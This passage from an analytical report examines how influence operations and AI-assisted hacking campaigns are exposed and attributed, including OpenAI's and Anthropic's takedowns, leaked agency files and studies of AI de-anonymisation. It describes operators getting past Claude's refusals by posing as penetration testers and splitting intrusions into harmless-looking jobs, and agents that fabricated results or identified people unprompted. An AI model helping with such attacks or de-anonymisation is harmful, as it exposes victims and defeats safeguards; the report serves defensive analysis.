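| Reports by researchers and Meta, September 2022 | From February 2023, VIGINUM found over 160 Facebook pages with more than 600 paid posts |
| VIGINUM's report, 19 July 2023 | The operators leased a new domain for RRN a week later |
| EU sanctions, July 2023 | Over a million messages in German on X around the New Year |
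| US sanctions, March 2024 | The operators renewed the RRN domain through an American registrar on 1 July |
| OpenAI's removal of accounts, May 2024 | RRN was still publishing that summer |
| Seizure of 32 domains, September 2024 | Pro-Russian campaign content was still on X in November |

The last entry comes from CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, which also found that X had responded inconsistently to reports of the campaign. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (May 2026) still described a working system of fake news sites, Telegram channels and bot accounts.

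The table can't show how much larger the campaign would have been without these responses. At the prices the operators paid, replacing all 32 domains would have cost about $150 to $1,400. The SDA also planned for "perishable" social media accounts, which suggests it treated removals as a running cost.

Platforms' spam filters had a clearer effect. In one planning document, the SDA warned against bulk-posting links to its own sites, because social networks treated the links as spam, deleted the comments and exposed the sites. It proposed posting memes and links to other people's articles instead.

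By 2025 the SDA was also involved in vandalism. In September, a group left severed pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris, and Laine and colleagues found an internal report on the operation among the leaked files. A few months later, a Serbian court convicted three men. Hired vandals have to travel and can go to prison, while the officials who directed them have faced sanctions at most.

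### What OpenAI could see in October 2026

AI companies have become another source of evidence about such operations. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. It named the Russian operation "Dark Clark". Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators worked mostly in Russian and hid their location with VPNs, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there.

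According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write up their work for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to write propaganda. The reports helped OpenAI, as Gambashidze's notes helped the FBI, because they described the operation from the inside.

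The reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators apparently controlled it through an invented person called Mia Clark. They recruited people in the region, who seem to have done honest research without knowing they worked for Russians.

People tend to exaggerate their success when reporting to a boss, so OpenAI had to look for evidence outside its own logs. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories planted in established news outlets appeared to have reached more people than posts from fake accounts. OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think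 tanks*).

OpenAI did not say who was responsible for Dark Clark, but it saw signs of a connection to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania. Reporters have described that organisation as a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group. Lautman (2026) adds in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly now controls the network. The case against the intelligence service depends on both links, and because both are uncertain, it is weaker than the case for either one. Chat records can show what the operators wrote to their superior, but not who that superior was or who paid the staff in Latin America.

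Much of the work still depended on people. Lautman describes operators who impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The Iranian group used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors, but someone at a real publication still had to accept the articles. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under seven invented names. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

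OpenAI can investigate only what passes through its own service, but an earlier case shows how outside evidence can fill gaps in what an AI company sees. In August 2026, OpenAI followed a set of AI-generated posts to a website full of copied academic work. The website belonged to the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. At least three of its listed affiliates were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Asking them cost almost nothing, and none of them had heard of the institute, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

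### GoLaxy, a company without an observed campaign

Investigators traced Doppelganger from its fake newspapers back to a company, but the exposure of GoLaxy, a Chinese firm that grew out of a state research institute, began with the company's internal documents. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University drew public attention to them in August 2025. The documents describe a system that collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles and uses AI to write messages for particular readers. GoLaxy had gathered material on at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

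The documents connect GoLaxy to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan, but they don't show that it had run a campaign in the United States. The company denied building a bot network or making psychological profiles. Investigators can get a name from a leaked document with little effort, but most of the attribution work remains. A sales document may describe a working product or one the firm only hopes to build, so investigators would have to find the system's posts to prove that it was in use. Those posts could be harder to find than Doppelganger's, because messages written for individual readers need not repeat the same text or lead to the same site.

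### Small effects and free publicity

There is little sign that Doppelganger changed many minds. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 leaked SDA documents and concluded that others had overestimated the campaign's impact. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* includes Doppelganger among operations that put quantity first, and notes that some AI-enabled campaigns of this kind get very little engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) also found that the company's services had not significantly increased the operators' audiences.

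*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a steady supply of covert messages achieves much. It reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

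The experiment covered one policy and a chatbot that people had chosen to talk to, so it is only indirect evidence about strangers' comments on X. The result for open persuasion is less reassuring than the main finding, because an operator could offer a chatbot that argues openly and hide only who is paying for it. Some operations don't need to persuade anyone. The pigs' heads were meant to inflame existing tensions, and frightening or angering a few people could be enough to do that.

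Pamment and Tsurtsumia also found that the SDA used Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position. The agency told its readers that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". Its evidence included Meta's description of Doppelganger as "the largest and most aggressive covert influence operation from Russia since 2017". The report on the pigs' heads ended with a long list of news articles. Officials in Moscow can count headlines more easily than they can check whether a meme changed a German voter's mind, so a public warning may help a weak contractor win more work.

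Publishing the evidence with a realistic estimate of the audience still makes more sense than keeping quiet. Sanctions and seizures need public reasons, other platforms can't remove accounts they haven't heard about, and the people outside those mosques had a right to know who was trying to set them against their neighbours. The estimate matters because "largest" described Doppelganger's output, but readers could easily take it as a measure of its influence.

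### Who pays for exposure now

Since 2025 the United States has closed or cut several of the bodies that did this work. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda until Congress let its mandate lapse in December 2024. The same month, the National Science Foundation ended grants for research on misinformation. In August the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated intelligence on such operations.

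Rubio said that the State Department office had cost more than $50 million a year and had helped to silence Americans. Critics of this research had long argued that officials and academics used foreign interference as a reason to press platforms over lawful speech at home. The objection is serious when a government advises platforms on what Americans may post, but it applies much less to tracing who paid for a copied newspaper site. Closing the offices cut spending on both kinds of work.

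European governments still fund some of the work of exposing these operations. VIGINUM is a state agency, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency published the study of the SDA's files. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to share information between countries. Journalists obtained both sets of leaked SDA files, but funding can't guarantee that someone will leak more.

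AI companies now do part of the work of exposing these operations, and they also decide what the public learns. OpenAI shared information on both October cases with the authorities but did not name the publications that had carried the Iranian articles. As a result, readers of those publications can't tell which articles were fake, and outside researchers can't easily check the count.

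## An AI-run intrusion campaign and the records that exposed it

Hackers who use a company's AI model leave the same kind of record with that company that propagandists left with OpenAI. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed that somebody was using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

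### How much of the work the model did

The operators built software that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Most jobs looked harmless on their own. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data, mostly with tools that anyone can download. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

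Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the number and pace of requests, which at times reached several per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes checking and approving its work.

Neither figure seems to include building the software, which was the hardest part according to Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein estimates that a campaign like this would have taken about ten people without AI. Claude also fabricated some results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. Nobody has published what the campaign cost the operators.

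The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. Ten days is fast, but Anthropic has not said how many people worked on the case. It named a country and gave the group a label but did not name any individual, and no arrest seems to have followed.

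### What an AI company's records add

An investigator who starts from a victim usually sees one break-in. Anthropic could see about 30 targets at once, including those where the attack failed, and could tell that they belonged to the same campaign. An AI company may hold several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness:

| Record | What it can show | How an abuser can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
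| Account details | An email address, a phone number, perhaps a name | Give false details or use somebody else's account |
| Payment | A card or bank customer | Use a stolen card or buy through a reseller |
| Connections and timing | A likely location and working hours | Hide behind a VPN or keep misleading hours |
| Prompts and files | Targets, tools, language and plans | Spread the work over several accounts or companies |

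Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The usage logs showed activity mostly between 9 am and 6 pm, none at weekends, and a pause during a Chinese holiday. An AI agent can run at any hour, so the schedule evidently reflected when the people who approved its work were working. Working hours are weak evidence by themselves, because several countries share China's time zone and an impostor could copy the schedule. Klein said he had other evidence that he could not disclose.

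In a later case, Anthropic learned more about the individuals involved. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, who used Claude against about 50 organisations. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. Anthropic does not explain how it found this out, but someone who used the same account for hacking and job applications would reveal a lot about themselves.

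The records are less useful for finding out who gave the orders. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single account and then to a French advertising agency, but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles. Skilled, large-scale intrusions also used to suggest a government with a trained team, but Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign, because lone hackers now use AI to run campaigns of the same kind.

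Anthropic chose to publish these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how often it identifies a person from its records. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. There seems to be no public count of how many it traced to a named person.

### Whether outsiders could check the attribution

Many security specialists complained that Anthropic's November 2025 report gave them nothing to check. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) explains that investigators usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers. Other organisations can search their own systems for these to learn whether the same group attacked them. Anthropic published none, and one consultant quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, objected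 that it had not even given defenders an "attribution hint".

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. Sharing them helps those partners protect themselves, and some may have been able to test the attribution. The public still has to rely on Anthropic's word, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its model is powerful and its investigators are good.

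Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned whether this was an ordinary spying operation. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model, and that an American company was likely to notice the activity. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. That is possible, but they may have chosen the model that worked best and expected their cover story to last longer.

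Officials then repeated the attribution without adding evidence. A letter from the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) described GTG-1002 as a Chinese state-sponsored group, citing Anthropic's own report. Senators Hassan and Ernst asked more useful questions, including when Anthropic had told the government and which agencies were involved in the investigation.

No independent confirmation seems to have appeared since. In September 2026 Anthropic called the operation "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker than the "high confidence" it expressed in 2025, though this may just be looser wording. Anthropic has published more about newer cases, including domain names and other technical details for some of them. Some of these cases also have support from outside Anthropic. Microsoft had already described hotel Wi-Fi attacks by a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage,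 and a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group led Anthropic to a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic.

### Attackers who run their own models

Attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no such records with an AI company. *BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who worked largely this way. He connected 12 AI agents and used them against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed break-ins at universities and emergency services and the theft of medical and personal data.

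He chose local models because commercial ones repeatedly refused to attack anything, not for secrecy. The commercial models helped him build his infrastructure, though some asked for proof that the work was legal. The local models were copies of freely available ones that somebody had altered so that they no longer refused. They were less capable and made frequent mistakes. Because he had told the agents not to bother him, they decided on their own that a Honduran military base was outside their task and skipped it.

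| | Changsha group | BOSSAI operator |
|---|---|---|
| Main model used for attacks | Claude, on Anthropic's service | Altered models on his own equipment |
| Organisations targeted | About 50 | Hundreds |
| Main evidence available | Records of use at the AI company | The operator's exposed infrastructure |
| People identified | Two students, not publicly named | One operator, not publicly named |
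| Known response | Anthropic banned the accounts | Possibly two detentions |

Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* reports that investigators in Taiwan identified three people suspected of selling stolen medical data to funeral homes and detained two of them. The article also discusses BOSSAI, but nobody seems to have confirmed that the operator Acronis studied is one of the suspects.

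Running a model locally can still leave records, because AI agents log their plans, commands and results, and anyone who gets into the attacker's computer can read them. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses prompt logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* mentions another Chinese-speaking hacker, whom researchers discovered because he had misconfigured his AI agent. These logs can reveal as much as an AI company's, but investigators usually get them only when the attacker makes a mistake.

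Even a large collection of files may not show who was responsible. In July 2026 attackers using open-source AI agents broke into 85 Taiwanese government accounts and took 2,500 personnel records in four days, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). Experts suspected Chinese hackers, but neither the government nor Dream, the Israeli company that found the attack, would confirm where it came from. TechRadar nevertheless wrote that China had launched it. Tenable thought the attacker was most likely a contractor or volunteer close to the Chinese state, rather than a state agency or somebody posing as Chinese, but it could not rule out the state. It also noted that only Dream had published an analysis of the files.

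Some attackers use AI without opening an account or paying for their own equipment. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that takes over models other people have left open to the internet. Any records on a machine running one of these models would lead first to its owner, as with a hijacked email account.

### Identifying people from what they write

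AI has made it cheaper to match an anonymous writer to a real person, as the forum test by Lermen and colleagues showed. In a more controlled test, they had a system try to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model summarised what each person had written, and a search picked the 100 closest accounts. Another model then chose one or none of them, and a stronger model checked the choice.

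When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Success depended heavily on how much people had written. In a test with film fans on Reddit, at 90% accuracy, the system matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Later studies have found similar results. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), agents given a few details from anonymised film ratings identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for an older method. In other tests, the agents sometimes linked data to individuals without being asked to.

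In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people so that they could check every answer. The best systems named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases, and two of the five best used models that anyone can download. Wen and Li also searched Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, which the company had partly redacted, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The people portrayed in the artificial interviews were probably easier to find, since they had all discussed themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work.

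A fair test of AI in police work would compare the same set of cases with and without it, counting the hours and money spent on each correct identification. None of the police investigations in Hong Kong, Latvia or New York included such a comparison. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign, but did not publish how much time this saved.

### The wrong person

In the forum test by Lermen and colleagues, agents named the wrong person for 25 of 338 users, or 7.4%. The researchers argue that agents would correctly identify a smaller share of ordinary users but should name the wrong person about as often. If so, the method could do a lot of harm in an investigation where few suspects can be found.

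Suppose police try it on 1,000 scam accounts, and only 50 of the people behind them have left enough writing online to be identifiable. At the 67% success rate from the forum test, the agents would correctly name about 34 people. They would also name about 74 innocent people, more than two thirds of everyone named. The searches would cost at most $4,000. Checking all 108 names at $500 each, the figure from the earlier SIM card example, would cost another $54,000, bringing the total to about $1,700 per offender identified. Most of the expense is now in checking names rather than searching for them, and police who skip the checks would risk treating innocent people as suspects.

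Asking a system how sure it is helps, but not always. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that six systems marked as high or very high confidence, the share of correct names rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. With another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 44% of the answers marked "high" were right. When Wen and Li changed facts in the interviews to protect the subjects, several systems treated the contradictions as transcription errors, a mistake that could send the wrong person to court in a criminal investigation.

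Abusers can use the same methods against lawful anonymous writers. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who worked alone, with AI help, to build a search engine from stolen databases that included health identifiers and justice system records. Anyone who found it on the dark web could search by name for people connected with a political movement.

Technical protections are weak so far. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews whose subjects AI had already identified and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one system still identified the subject in 85.3% of them. Telling the model to respect privacy worked better, but in 37% of the cases where it withheld a name, it had already found the name, and anyone with access to its search results could read it there.

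### Making AI and cloud companies check their customers

If AI and cloud companies verified their customers, an investigator could start with a name instead of an email address. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identities of foreign customers. The rule was still a proposal in mid-2025. Some AI companies voluntarily verify certain customers, and OpenAI has a verification process for organisations that connect their own software to its models.

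Checking every customer's identity would cost a lot per abuser found. Meta was quoted $20 a check for verifying advertisers. At that price, checking a million customers would cost $20 million. If the checks exposed 832 abusers, the number of accounts Anthropic banned in a year, finding each abuser would cost about $24,000, even if none of them used fake documents. A company could spend less by checking only customers who use the tools most suited to hacking.

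Determined abusers can get around the checks in several ways. One hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Anthropic points out that stolen keys also help hide the abuser, because the activity seems to come from the keys' owners. The hacktivist switched between keys and mixed his requests with the owners' normal traffic. Any verified name attached to a key would have been that of an innocent person, as with a SIM farm.

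Resellers cause a similar problem, since the AI company knows the reseller but not the person who bought access from it. Some resellers are criminals. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole the customers' Claude login details to sell to other resellers.

Identity checks can also fail when the documents are real. A Russian-speaking criminal sent victims to fake verification pages that passed everything they entered to the real service. Once the victims had verified their identities, he took over their sessions. He also used automated tools to get past sign-up checks on exchanges and marketplaces. Anthropic did not report that he used either method to open accounts with AI companies, but similar checks at those companies would face the same attacks.

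Like SIM registration, verification would mainly catch careless abusers and make abuse harder to launch for the rest. But the company would then hold people's legal names alongside their questions to its models, including questions about illnesses, debts or an employer's crimes. A court order or a data breach could expose both.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) cites ProxyGPT, a system proposed to keep users anonymous by having volunteers pass their questions to a chatbot. An abuser could use such a service too, and the chatbot company's records would then point to the volunteer. If governments banned these services, a whistleblower could still run a private model with suitable equipment and some technical skill, but a criminal could just buy a stolen key.
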